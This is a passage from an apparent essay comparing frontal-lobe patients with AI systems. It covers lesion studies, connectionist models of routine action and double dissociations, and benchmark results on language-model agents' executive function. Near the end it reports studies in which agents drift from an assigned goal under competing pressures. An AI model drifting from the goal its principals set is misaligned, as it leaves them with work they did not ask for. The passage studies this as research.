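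As a made-up example of how strong this effect could be, suppose a lesion has a 10% chance of damaging any given component. Performance on a simple test that needs two components would then be impaired in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of patients, and performance on a lifelike task that needs ten would be impaired in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Many patients would pass the simple test and fail the lifelike task, which looks like the frontal lobe paradox, even though none had lost anything that could be called agency.

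This explanation fits the first meaning of "distributed" but not the second. If damage in many places can cause someone to fail a task, many regions may each be necessary for it. Damage anywhere would cause few failures if other regions could always take over.

With a sample of 32 and the strict threshold that Smith's group used for lesion damage, a true correlation would have to be about 0.5 to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant. The correlation between damage to the multiple-demand network and wrong answers on Situations was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. That range includes no relationship, but also one as strong as the relationship with Culture Fair IQ. As with the null results of Cipolotti and colleagues, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence against a role for the default mode network is better. The correlation between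 damage to that network and Hotel scores was −0.06, with an interval from about −0.40 to 0.30, so a strong link is unlikely.

The weak correlations between tasks are also less informative than they look. Chance affects any score that comes from a single nine-minute attempt, and it shrinks correlations according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

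The correlation between Hotel scores and answer times on Situations was 0.31. If half the variation in each score were due to chance, giving reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The study doesn't report reliabilities for these tasks, so a common process of moderate importance could still exist.

If control can fail in many places, larger lesions should damage more components and do more harm, but total lesion size did not predict performance on any of the tasks. The sample may also have been too small to detect this effect, but in that case the data are not strong evidence for that view.

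Scoring may explain some of the scatter in lesion locations. Burgess's study linked planning, memory for the rules and rule-following to different areas. The Hotel task's single total combines failures in all three, so the lesions behind a poor total would look scattered even if each kind of failure had its own location. Switch Time was meant to be a purer measure, but the patients were slower even when the task stayed the same (2.4 seconds per answer, against 1.6), so a run of 12 turns gave them more time to become absorbed.

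### A map of 182 injuries

Barbey and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 182 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. They divided the brain into small cubes and, for each cube damaged in at least four veterans, compared those veterans' scores with everyone else's. Their executive score combined five tests: verbal fluency, card sorting, a planning puzzle with a tower, Twenty Questions, and Trail Making (a timed test of connecting items in order).

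Low executive scores were associated with damage to several areas of the left frontal lobe, to parts of the parietal lobe, and to white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between regions. Card sorting, which clinicians have long treated as a frontal test, was one of four tests with this pattern, though this version differed from the Wisconsin test. So people can do badly at card sorting after damage outside the frontal lobes, although the map may exaggerate how often this happens. A bullet or piece of shrapnel can damage several regions at once, and comparing one cube at a time can't fully separate the effects of damage to each region.

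The white matter result is probably the most interesting for this view. Damage to a bundle of fibres can stop two healthy regions from working together, so a person might lose an ability without losing any region that performs it. But Barbey's group call the network "remarkably circumscribed" and propose that it works as a "central system" for integration and control. Their map is evidence that many regions take part in control, but also that particular regions matter.

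The map is also nearly a map of general intelligence, because the veterans' executive scores correlated at 0.87 with their scores for *g*. One exception was an area near the left frontal pole, which was associated with executive scores but not with *g*. Burgess had linked the same region to following rules and switching tasks. The study adds little about planning, because the planning puzzle produced no significant map. It adds nothing about losses of drive like LD's, because the sample did not include damage to structures beneath the cortex.

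### Making coffee without a goal unit

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a small artificial network that performs the steps of one kind of behaviour, making a hot drink, in the right order with nothing directing them. Lesion studies can't show how this could happen. Botvinick and Plaut were arguing against theories that give every routine its own schema, such as Norman and Shallice's.

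The network's input units describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, such as a cup of clear liquid and a spoon. It has 19 output units, one for each action, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". Between them are 50 hidden units that have no assigned meaning. At each step, the activation of hidden unit *j* is

*a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ))

where the sum covers every unit *i* that feeds into it and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. Those units include the hidden units themselves, as they were one step earlier. This loop is what makes the network recurrent, and it is the network's only memory. The most active output unit determines the action, a simulated kitchen changes accordingly, and the next step begins.

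Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on correct sequences for making coffee (37 steps) and tea (20 steps), adjusting its connections whenever it chose the wrong next action. The training also included 267 single-step examples of what a person could sensibly do with the objects in view. After 20,000 passes through the training set, the network made 300 drinks without a mistake. In 200 of these runs, it received an instruction to make coffee or tea at the first step only. In the other 100, it received no instruction and made 55 coffees and 45 teas, depending on its random starting state.

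The task is difficult when the same scene calls for different actions. After the network has stirred sugar into a cup of brown liquid, it should put the spoon down and drink if it is making tea, but it may need to look for the cream if it is making coffee. Nothing in view shows which drink it is making. Botvinick and Plaut found that the pattern across the hidden units during sugar-adding was almost the same for both drinks, but a slight difference encoded which drink was under way. The same 50 units also encoded the current step.

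They argue that this handles some ordinary situations better than schemas do. Their example is a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. In a theory with a schema for each routine, a single coffee schema would get the sugar wrong, while three separate schemas wouldn't capture how much the routines have in common. The network learned all three versions, using similar patterns for the steps they shared.

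### What noise does to the network

To imitate distraction and brain damage, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden units after each step. With a little noise, the network made the kind of slips that healthy people make, usually completing a subtask correctly but in the wrong place, such as adding sugar twice or putting cream in tea. The odds of putting cream in tea rose from 0.02 when the training contained five times as much tea as coffee to 0.15 when it contained five times as much coffee as tea. On this account, the similar mistake of the man who put on his gardening boots doesn't require a supervisor whose attention lapsed. His record of what he was doing only had to blur enough to resemble the record of something he did more often.

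The network also made a prediction that Botvinick and Plaut did not build in. Its patterns for different contexts are most alike in the middle of a subtask, so noise there causes more errors than noise near the end, although the errors appear only at the next transition. Botvinick and Bylsma tested this by interrupting people who were making coffee, and found more errors after interruptions in the middle. This result is better evidence for the model than its resemblance to errors that were already known.

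With more noise, the network also made errors within subtasks, as people with action disorganisation syndrome do. This condition can follow damage to the frontal lobes or other parts of the brain. People who have it leave out or repeat steps of everyday tasks, or use the wrong object. Actions outside any completed subtask rose from 3% of the network's total at a moderate level of noise to 58% at the highest. As the network made more errors, a growing share of them were omissions. Patients show the same pattern, which Cooper and Shallice's earlier model had not reproduced.

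The network's errors match patients' errors imperfectly. At one level of noise, 77% of the network's errors were omissions, while studies of patients typically find 30 to 40%, though the share is much higher in the worst cases. Noise is also only one way to simulate damage. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that, in a different network, several standard ways of simulating damage could produce different behaviour, and that the differences could depend on seemingly irrelevant features of the training examples. A network that makes patients' errors under one kind of damage might therefore not make them under another.

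### The case for explicit goals

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared this network with their own model and concluded that explicit schemas and goals are still needed to explain people's flexibility. Someone who wants sweet coffee and finds the sugar bowl empty can use honey or ask a neighbour for sugar. The network learned which actions tend to follow which, but nothing in it represents sweetness as the reason for adding sugar.

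Some other work supports them. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances and their choices did not depend only on how often steps had occurred together. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises the network for failing to explain goal-directed behaviour and for learning in an implausible way, and suggests reinforcement learning to fix both. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal later built a model of routine action around goals and subgoals, described in *The Goal Circuit Model*. *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes* (Badre and Desrochers, 2019) also holds that making coffee requires an overarching goal, which stays in the background while a person sets and completes smaller ones.

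Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for basic flaws in the theory. This is fair up to a point, since other recurrent networks need not share the limits of one with 50 hidden units that was trained to make two drinks. But a theory of flexible behaviour needs a model that behaves flexibly, and the 2004 network did not show this flexibility.

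Neither side can settle the matter from the structure of the task. *Everyday robotic action* notes that "going on vacation" is easy to describe as a hierarchy, since it includes packing, loading the car and driving, but that the mind need not be organised in the same way.

The dispute also covers only part of the question of control. Making coffee is a routine, so if Botvinick and Plaut are right, they have replaced only the lower level of Norman and Shallice's theory. R.P. and the man on the golf course had trouble with what the upper level is supposed to do, which a network that only makes familiar drinks can't explain.

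Even in this network, some of the control can be described separately. Botvinick and Plaut held the scene constant at the end of the sugar-adding step and moved the pattern of hidden-unit activity in small steps from its tea version to its coffee version. The network's preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking for the cream. They could therefore identify and change the information about which drink was being made, although no unit was reserved for it. Other artificial networks do develop a separate control part, so training doesn't always spread control across the whole network.

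The network poses the greatest problem for premise 2 when the noise is mild. At that level, it could still carry out the steps for adding sugar or cream, but it made errors in which to do next. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the routines had survived and a separate organiser had failed, when the same 50 units did both jobs.

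## Whether losing a function shows how it could be added

Researchers can easily mistake one mechanism that does two jobs, like the coffee-making network, for two separate parts. Neuropsychologists try to avoid this mistake by looking for double dissociations. But even a perfect double dissociation only shows what happens when an adult loses a part, while the forecast is about what happens when a system that never had the part gains it.

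### From two patients to two parts

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes a well-known example from memory research. After surgeons removed tissue from both his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because HM might have lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice reported on KF, who had the reverse problem after a head injury. When he was given two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. Under the leading theory, his long-term memory should have been poor too, and Shallice at first thought the case was theoretically impossible.

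The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of memory depend on partly separate components, and that each man had damage to a different one. This assumes that an injury can remove or impair components but can't create new ones. If brains rebuilt themselves in new ways after every injury, patients would reveal little about healthy minds.

Shallice later showed that even two opposite patterns can come from damage to a single component. In an invented example, two tasks depend on the same component. Scores on task 1 stay high until the damage is severe, then collapse, while scores on task 2 fall steadily. A patient with light damage might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and one with heavy damage might score 5 and 20. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, only because they have lost different amounts of the same thing. A stricter test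 requires each patient to do better than the other on one of the tasks. This pair fails it because the patient with light damage does better on both.

### Plaut's network

In 1995, David Plaut showed that a double dissociation can look like evidence of two components that don't exist. He used a small artificial network that mapped written words to their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough meaning by linking the letters, through intermediate units, to units that represented features of meaning, such as "does fly" or "made of wood". A second set formed a loop that refined this rough meaning. Concrete words such as "dog" had more features than abstract words such as "plan", so the loop helped more with concrete words.

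According to Davies, removing 20% of the input connections in Plaut's network severely impaired its reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the loop impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Patients show both patterns. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), mentions one who could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network used all its connections for both types of word and had no separate store for either, so the patients' scores alone aren't enough to infer that the brain has one store for each type.

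Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The way in and the loop did different jobs, so the double dissociation did reveal two parts, though not the ones that the two types of word suggest. This seems right, and it applies to agency too. If one patient can state a plan but not follow it and another shows the reverse, they may well have damage to different parts, but those parts need not be "knowledge" and "agency".

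Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested a simpler network with no intermediate units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words. Damage to one set of connections was therefore enough to produce both patterns. However, they counted any difference between the two types of word, even a small one, which is a much weaker standard than the two real patients met. Damage to the loop almost always hurt concrete words more, so even this simple network had become partly specialised.

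### How neuropsychologists defend the method

Davies's reply to Plaut and other critics is that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociations to be proof. They choose the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and network models have given them more explanations to choose from. He puts the point in terms of probability. If *T*₂ is the theory that two tasks depend on separate routes, *T*₁ the theory that they share one, and *DD* a double dissociation, then

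P(*T*₂ | *DD*) / P(*T*₁ | *DD*) = [P(*DD* | *T*₂) / P(*DD* | *T*₁)] × [P(*T*₂) / P(*T*₁)]

A double dissociation is evidence for separate routes to the extent that it is more likely with them than without them. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By a strict standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the opposite. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation, despite having only a single route, is therefore 2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

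Double dissociations are weaker evidence than this suggests, because researchers look for striking cases to publish instead of picking patients at random. Anyone who examined all 13,720 copies would have found the one odd network and could have reported a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve. The number of patients researchers looked through therefore matters, but case reports rarely include it.

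Bullinaria offers a different defence, arguing that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module in its own right. In his simulations with Nick Chater, the apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, leaving only single dissociations, in which regular items survived better than irregular ones. Brains are very large networks, so chance damage to a single uniform system may be a less likely explanation for double dissociations in patients than in small models. Chater still concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits.

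Davies agrees with Plunkett and Bandelow that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two patients have lesions in different places. The cases that separate drive from executive ability meet this condition, since the lesions are in the lower and upper parts of the pallidum.

Recovery may also make a deficit look more selective than the injury alone would. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a reading network, its performance at first differed only slightly between types of word, but retraining turned that difference into a strong dissociation. Many of the patients in lesion studies had lived with their injuries for months or years, so what looks like the loss of one component may partly result from how the rest of the brain relearned.

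### Removing is not the reverse of adding

Suppose all these problems were solved and a lesion study showed that control is separate from knowledge in adults. Write *P*(*K*, *c*) for how well someone performs with a body of knowledge and skill *K*, where *c* is 1 if control works and 0 if it doesn't. A lesion study of adults measures

*P*(*K*₁, 1) − *P*(*K*₁, 0)

where *K*₁ is knowledge that the person acquired while control was working. The forecast needs a different quantity,

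*P*(*K*₀, 1) − *P*(*K*₀, 0)

where *K*₀ is what a system learned without control. The two are equal if *K*₀ is as good as *K*₁ for the tasks in question, but a lesion study of adults can't show whether it is.

A theory of reading shows how losing a function could differ from acquiring it. Plaut and his colleagues proposed that people can get from a printed word to its sound directly or by way of its meaning. If the route through meaning helps while a child is learning, the direct route never has to handle irregular words such as "pint" on its own. Damage to the route through meaning then leaves the patient relying on the direct route and reading "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Davies concludes more generally that two parts can operate independently but depend on each other during learning.

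In this example, the surviving route is weaker because it always operated alongside another route. Knowledge that survives a loss of control, by contrast, is probably stronger because it developed alongside control. Before their brain damage, EVR and R.P. had spent decades finishing what they started, noticing mistakes and practising things they found difficult. They may have gained much of the knowledge that survived their injuries because their frontal lobes had once worked.

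### People injured in infancy

People whose frontal lobes were damaged before they had learned much are the closest human equivalent of a system that developed without control. For decades, the only detailed case was J.P., born in 1912. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) reports that by the age of three he was wandering more than a mile from home without showing fear, and punishment made no difference. He was reasonably good at school subjects but needed almost constant supervision to stay on task. As an adult he stole cars for joyrides, could not keep a job for more than a few months, and had "big ideas" that he never turned into plans. Yet his intelligence was about average. When he was about 21, a surgeon found a shrunken left frontal lobe and could not identify any cortex where the right one should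 have been. The damage probably dated from birth, though a fall at the age of four might have caused it.

To find out how typical J.P. was, Anderson and colleagues examined all seven people in their registry who had damage focused on the prefrontal cortex from before they were about five. Six had severe social impairments, and none of the three adults among those six could live independently. Five of the six fitted J.P.'s pattern of serious social problems with generally normal intelligence, and the sixth had broader cognitive problems. The seventh person had no significant impairment. None of seven other people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes showed J.P.'s pattern.

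These results give premise 2 some support, because people acquired language and ordinary schooling even though part of their prefrontal cortex had been damaged from the start. But most of the damage was partial, and three of the seven people had damage only on the right side, so the remaining tissue may have supported much of this learning. The person who rated their behaviour knew the purpose of the study, and the intelligence tests were Wechsler scales, which can miss a loss of fluid intelligence. Many of J.P.'s problems were social and emotional, so he was not simply a knowledgeable person who lacked agency.

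Two young adults injured before the age of 16 months show that early damage can also affect what a person knows. Both had normal intellectual abilities but poor control over their behaviour. People who suffer similar damage as adults can usually say what someone ought to do in a difficult social situation, even if they wouldn't do it themselves, but these two could not. They reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level typical of ten-year-olds, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

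The effects can be even wider. Bonnier, Costet and colleagues (2010), in *Early Bifrontal Brain Injury*, followed a boy who developed normally until he fell six metres at 19 months and damaged both frontal lobes. Around his third birthday he spoke only about five words and could not tell a circle from a square. His first IQ score, at nearly five, was on the border of the normal range. Over the next five years he kept learning but stayed about as far behind other children, and his drawing, writing and spontaneous speech also suffered. Bonnier and colleagues think that problems with inhibition, flexibility and working memory contributed to his other difficulties. One case can't establish this, especially as the boy also had damage outside the frontal cortex and later developed epilepsy. However, they cite a series of children in which frontal injuries impaired both executive skills and general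 intelligence, and earlier injuries led to worse results.

Frontal tissue may also help children recover from damage elsewhere in the brain. Children who suffer damage to a single area on one side of the brain before six months of age often fall behind in language and then catch up. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, reports that outcomes are considerably worse when the damage is widespread or affects frontal regions, and suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps organise the recovery.

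Other studies point the other way. *Patricia Goldman-Rakic*, an account of the neuroscientist's work, describes monkeys that lost part of the outer prefrontal cortex when they were five days old. They later learned a delayed-response task, which requires remembering something over a short wait, as well as healthy monkeys did, whereas monkeys that had the same damage in adulthood did not. One proposed explanation is that new connections allowed other regions to take over. In people, *Neuropsychological and neurobehavioral outcome following childhood arterial ischemic stroke* found that children who had their strokes earlier did better on sequencing and switching tasks.

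So early frontal damage sometimes leaves general intelligence intact, which supports the forecast. Sometimes it holds back much more than control, which suggests that what a system learns depends on having control while it learns. And sometimes it does less harm than the same damage in an adult, which suggests that control need not come from one particular part. Nobody in these studies later received the missing part, so the studies provide evidence about *K*₀ but not about the gain from adding control to it.

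### Control arrives slowly in every child

In one sense, every child does gain control late, since young children talk fluently years before they can make complicated plans. Mumford connects this to myelin, the insulation that long nerve fibres need to work properly. Myelin forms quickly in the first five years and again in adolescence, and the largest share of it is in the long tracts between sensory areas and the frontal lobes. He notes that a five-year-old can imagine the future and invent a game, but can't yet build a plan out of smaller plans or allow for different outcomes along the way.

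This shows that language can come first and planning later, as the forecast requires. It doesn't show a sudden release of ability, because the connections mature in spurts over many years, while the child is practising planning and learning everything else. The timing is also only a correlation, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from new connections and how much from practice.

Control in childhood may also depend on more than the frontal lobes. *Visuospatial Attention and Saccadic Inhibitory Control in Children With Cerebral Palsy* cites studies in which children needed the whole brain intact for normal executive performance. It also found that children with early brain injuries had trouble controlling their eye movements but reached an almost normal level by about 15 or 16.

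### What an artificial agent loses

With artificial agents, researchers know exactly how each part learned. Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent with a default network and a control network, and it ignored the goal cue without its control network. They made the default network's connections noisy and rewarded it for tolerating more noise, which limits how much information the connections can carry. Handling the goal cue takes information, so the control network came to do it, although nobody had designed either network to hold the goal.

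In their second test, they trained the agent on the Stroop task, with an instruction either to read a word or to name its ink colour. The default network learned to ignore both the instruction and the colour, and to use only the word. If someone removed the control network and attached a device that only stored the instruction "name the colour", the default network still could not name colours, because it had never learned to use them. The agent would seem to have lost only control, but it would also have lost part of the skill.

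A frontal patient who can name the colour of a plain patch but struggles with the Stroop test still has the skill of naming colours, but fails to use it when the colour conflicts with a written word. A lesion predicts a gain from added control only in cases like this, where the skill itself survives.

The agent's training objective also allows a rough calculation of what a controller could add to a finished network. Suppose the default policy π₀ is fixed and there is one decision to make. The controller that best balances reward against departing from the default then chooses action *a* with probability

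π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) e^(*R*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*

where *R*(*a*) is the reward for the action, λ is the price of departing from the default, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the right action earns 1, the others earn nothing, and λ is 0.2. The controller then multiplies the odds of the right action by e⁵, or about 148.

| Chance of the right action without the controller | Chance with it |
|---|---|
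| 9% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |

The same controller brings a large gain in the first case and almost none in the last. The gain depends on whether the finished network already gives the right action a reasonable chance, which is a more precise way of asking whether the network has unused capability. A lower λ would let the controller force through even unlikely actions, but then the controller would mostly determine the action itself. The calculation also assumes that the controller has *R*(*a*), which specifies which action serves the goal. Working that out may be the hardest part in an unfamiliar situation.

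### Can a controller be trained separately?

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that one learning process trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second learning system. In their theory, dopamine, a chemical signal that responds to unexpected rewards, slowly adjusts the connections of a recurrent network over many related tasks. Eventually the network can learn a new task by changing only its activity, not its connections. In a simulation, a network that had practised on many pairs of slot machines could try out a new pair, find the better one and stick with it, even after the researchers had stopped all changes to its connections.

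If the theory is right, the network becomes useful only through long training, and an untrained network with the same layout would add nothing. But a trained network can handle new tasks of a familiar kind, so the theory allows for training a controller in one place and using it in another.

Attaching the controller would still be difficult. Two networks can learn the same task but store the information in different hidden units, so a controller that has learned to read and influence one may not work with the other. A shared format avoids this problem. In the agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues, the default network passes on a list of action probabilities, which any controller could in principle use. Text can serve as the shared format for a language model, which is why a scaffold can work without access to the model's parameters. But the controller receives only the information that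 the format carries. A list of probabilities doesn't show why the network rated an action as likely, or what information the network detected but didn't pass on.

Joint training may also be better than attaching the parts later. In a navigation task, the two-network agent learned to reach new goals faster than an agent with the same architecture but without the pressure for simplicity. Moskovitz and colleagues trained the two networks together, so it's unclear how much of this advantage would remain if one had finished learning before the other began.

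There is better evidence that the rest of a network can adapt after losing a part. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model in which each layer has 64 small sub-networks, or "experts", and uses eight of them for each fragment of text. They overwrote the experts that mattered most for grammar or for meaning with random numbers. They then kept those experts fixed and retrained the intact ones on everyday conversations, which restored a significant part of the lost ability. The experiment tested language rather than control, but it shows that retraining the remaining parts may be enough to restore a function without replacing the lost part.

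### When a lesion would predict a gain

For damage in patients to predict what a system would gain from added control, four things would have to be true:

- **The lesion removed control and left the skills alone.** R.P.'s pager is good evidence of this for her morning routine, because short messages were enough to speed it up. The Stroop agent shows that it isn't true of every system that loses a controller.
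- **The system learned equally useful skills without control.** The people with normal intelligence after early frontal injuries suggest that much general knowledge can develop this way. The two young adults who lacked social knowledge suggest that some of it can't.
- **The controller can get the information it needs and influence the right actions.** An adult brain has connections for this that took about twenty years to mature, and lesion studies can't show whether a quick substitute would do.
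- **The rest of the system can stay as it is.** If it needs extensive retraining, the gain may be real, but it won't come simply from switching on something that was waiting to be used.

A direct test would be to have other people supply control to someone who had never had much of their own. J.P.'s schooling came close to this. With almost constant supervision he did reasonably well in his subjects, so other people's control did let him use some of his ability. But the supervision had to continue, and after years of it he still could not hold a job.

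## Whether language models resemble patients with frontal damage

J.P. did reasonably well at school as long as someone kept him on task. Chatbots seem to depend on their users similarly, since they know a lot but produce nothing until asked. This resemblance is the basis of premise 1, the claim that language models know and reason a great deal but have little agency. Lesion studies can't test that claim, because it is about the models.

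Tian and colleagues make the strongest version of this comparison. They argue that a decade of building larger models has produced an equivalent of the back of the cortex, which they associate with knowledge and pattern recognition, but nothing like a prefrontal cortex. They write that patients with prefrontal damage keep their language and knowledge but "categorically fail at multi-step planning and goal execution", and that today's leading models are in the same condition. They propose a software layer to divide up tasks, manage memory and choose tools, with a module named after the anterior cingulate to catch errors and drift. The comparison with patients is part of their argument for running this layer on the user's own device.

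When Mumford says that phones and chatbots lack a frontal lobe, he means more loosely that they provide what people request and don't act on their own. With models that do act, he worries mostly that they understand people poorly. In one of his examples, an employee jokingly asked a model that ran an office vending machine for a cube of tungsten, and the model ordered a stock of cubes that did not sell. A shopkeeper who did this would seem naive about customers rather than unable to carry out a plan.

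The clinical record doesn't support the word "categorically". In the shopping mall study, people with ventromedial damage still attempted, on average, more than half of the tasks on the Six Elements Test. Burgess's patients with damage near the left frontal pole could make a plan but had trouble keeping to it. Many patients also lose some fluid intelligence, so their reasoning isn't always intact. More accurately, some people with prefrontal damage organise their activities much worse than one would expect from their test scores. This is a difference of degree, so it is more useful to ask how far models' performance as agents falls below what one would expect from their knowledge and reasoning.

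Tian and colleagues also weaken their own claim that agency can't emerge from more training. They say that current agent software works despite inefficient planning because large models "can often recover through brute-force reasoning", and they describe self-correction as something that now emerges from a model's parameters. If so, large models already have some of the control they supposedly lack, and the argument for a separate layer applies mainly to small models that fit on a phone. Even if pretraining couldn't produce agency, reinforcement learning might, without a separate layer.

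### Card sorting and hidden tokens

Several groups have given language models clinical tests of executive function, and the early results on card sorting conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was substantially less accurate than people, even though the models were told that the rule would change. Accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer. But *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports the opposite in its title.

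Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on card sorting, matrix puzzles like Raven's and a test of spatial working memory. In the memory test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until it turns up, and it then moves to a box that has not yet held it. The score is

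score = (tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

so a player who finds every token but wastes 10 of 50 guesses scores 0.8. Each test came in text and image versions, some of them harder than others. Eleven people took the card sorting and memory tests.

When the tests were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three. On the matrix puzzles, GPT-5 got 54% right when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it produced the answer itself, while small groups of volunteers averaged 43% and 44%. This counts against comparing the models to frontal patients, who tend to do worse than healthy people on such puzzles. On Duncan's theory, a system this good at new problems should also have considerable control.

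Most models did worse with images. Some scored close to zero on the harder image version of the memory test. In card sorting, the weaker models made two kinds of error that a neuropsychologist would recognize. They drifted away from a rule after finding it, or went back to one that feedback had already ruled out. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information that is available to them, whereas people have trouble holding it in mind.

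At least some of these errors have a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-5 probably misread the images. A model that misreads which boxes are open will open some of them again, however well it keeps track of its moves. GPT-5's score on the memory test rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text added nothing about where the tokens might be. A general failure of control should have lowered its score on both versions.

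The tests also don't measure the ability to keep things in mind, which is the component of agency that matters most for the comparison. The models could see the full history of their moves, so they didn't have to remember it. When people got the same help, their average on the memory test rose from 0.900 to 0.981. Automatic notes that restated the situation every turn didn't significantly change the models' memory scores. They helped somewhat more with card sorting, but that effect fell just short of significance. R.P.'s pager worked because she could already get ready. The notes helped the models little, either because the models were already using the history well or because they lacked something other than reminders.

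### When a working tool stops working

Card sorting in a chat window is still a short exercise in which the examiner prompts every response. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a version for agents that work with tools inside a scaffold. The agent handled 90 scheduling requests in a row. It had three groups of tools for finding a meeting time. The groups did the same job under different names, and only one worked at a time. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second for the next 25. After that, the working group could change twice more, either to one the agent had used before or to the third, which had never worked. The agent wasn't told about any change and could discover it only when calls to the old tools began to fail.

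Ye measured how many requests the agent completed, and also how narrowly it kept to the working group. If *s*ₖ is the share of its calls that went to the working group after change *k*, then

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

An agent can complete every request and still have a low Φ. For example, an agent that always calls the working group and one other has *s* = 0.5, and its Φ after two changes is 0.25.

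| Model | General capability index | Requests completed after a change to the third group | Φ, usual instructions | Φ, with added advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 37 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Gemini often kept using tools that no longer worked, and so did DeepSeek in the runs where it had settled on the wrong group early. This looks like perseveration. GPT-5.5 instead has a low Φ because it kept calling several groups at once, which wasted calls but usually completed the task. It used a single fixed set of groups in only 9% of the periods between changes, compared with 50 to 66% for the other models.

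The added advice was to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. It greatly changed the behaviour of the two more capable models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and barely changed the other two. Ye did not tell the agents which tools worked, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the strategy once someone suggested it. But the advice supplied a strategy, whereas the tones in Manly's study only interrupted patients, so the improvement doesn't show that the models already had the right plan and failed to act on it.

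With only four models, the link between general capability and adaptability could be a coincidence. But Duncan found the same pattern in people, who were more likely to neglect a rule if they had lower fluid intelligence. A missing executive part would not explain why the more capable models do better, since all four are assumed to lack one.

An agent can also lose its goal when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressures towards competing ones. All the models drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. That model is now old, and its result already rules out the idea that language models can't hold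 a goal for long. The other models' drift correlated with a growing tendency to imitate patterns in the earlier text, which resembles habit taking over more than forgetting.

### Work that takes hours

EVR and R.P. did well on some standard tests but failed at ordinary life, so the fairest test of the comparison is long work with little structure. ORGWorld, a set of simulated nine-hour workdays, resembles the Multiple Errands Test because both require handling changing responsibilities and obeying rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The low scores of most models fit the comparison with patients, but the top two scores do not, since all the models should do badly if they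 fail because of the kind of system they are.

Models have also become good at some tasks that take many steps. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 demands more, because an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

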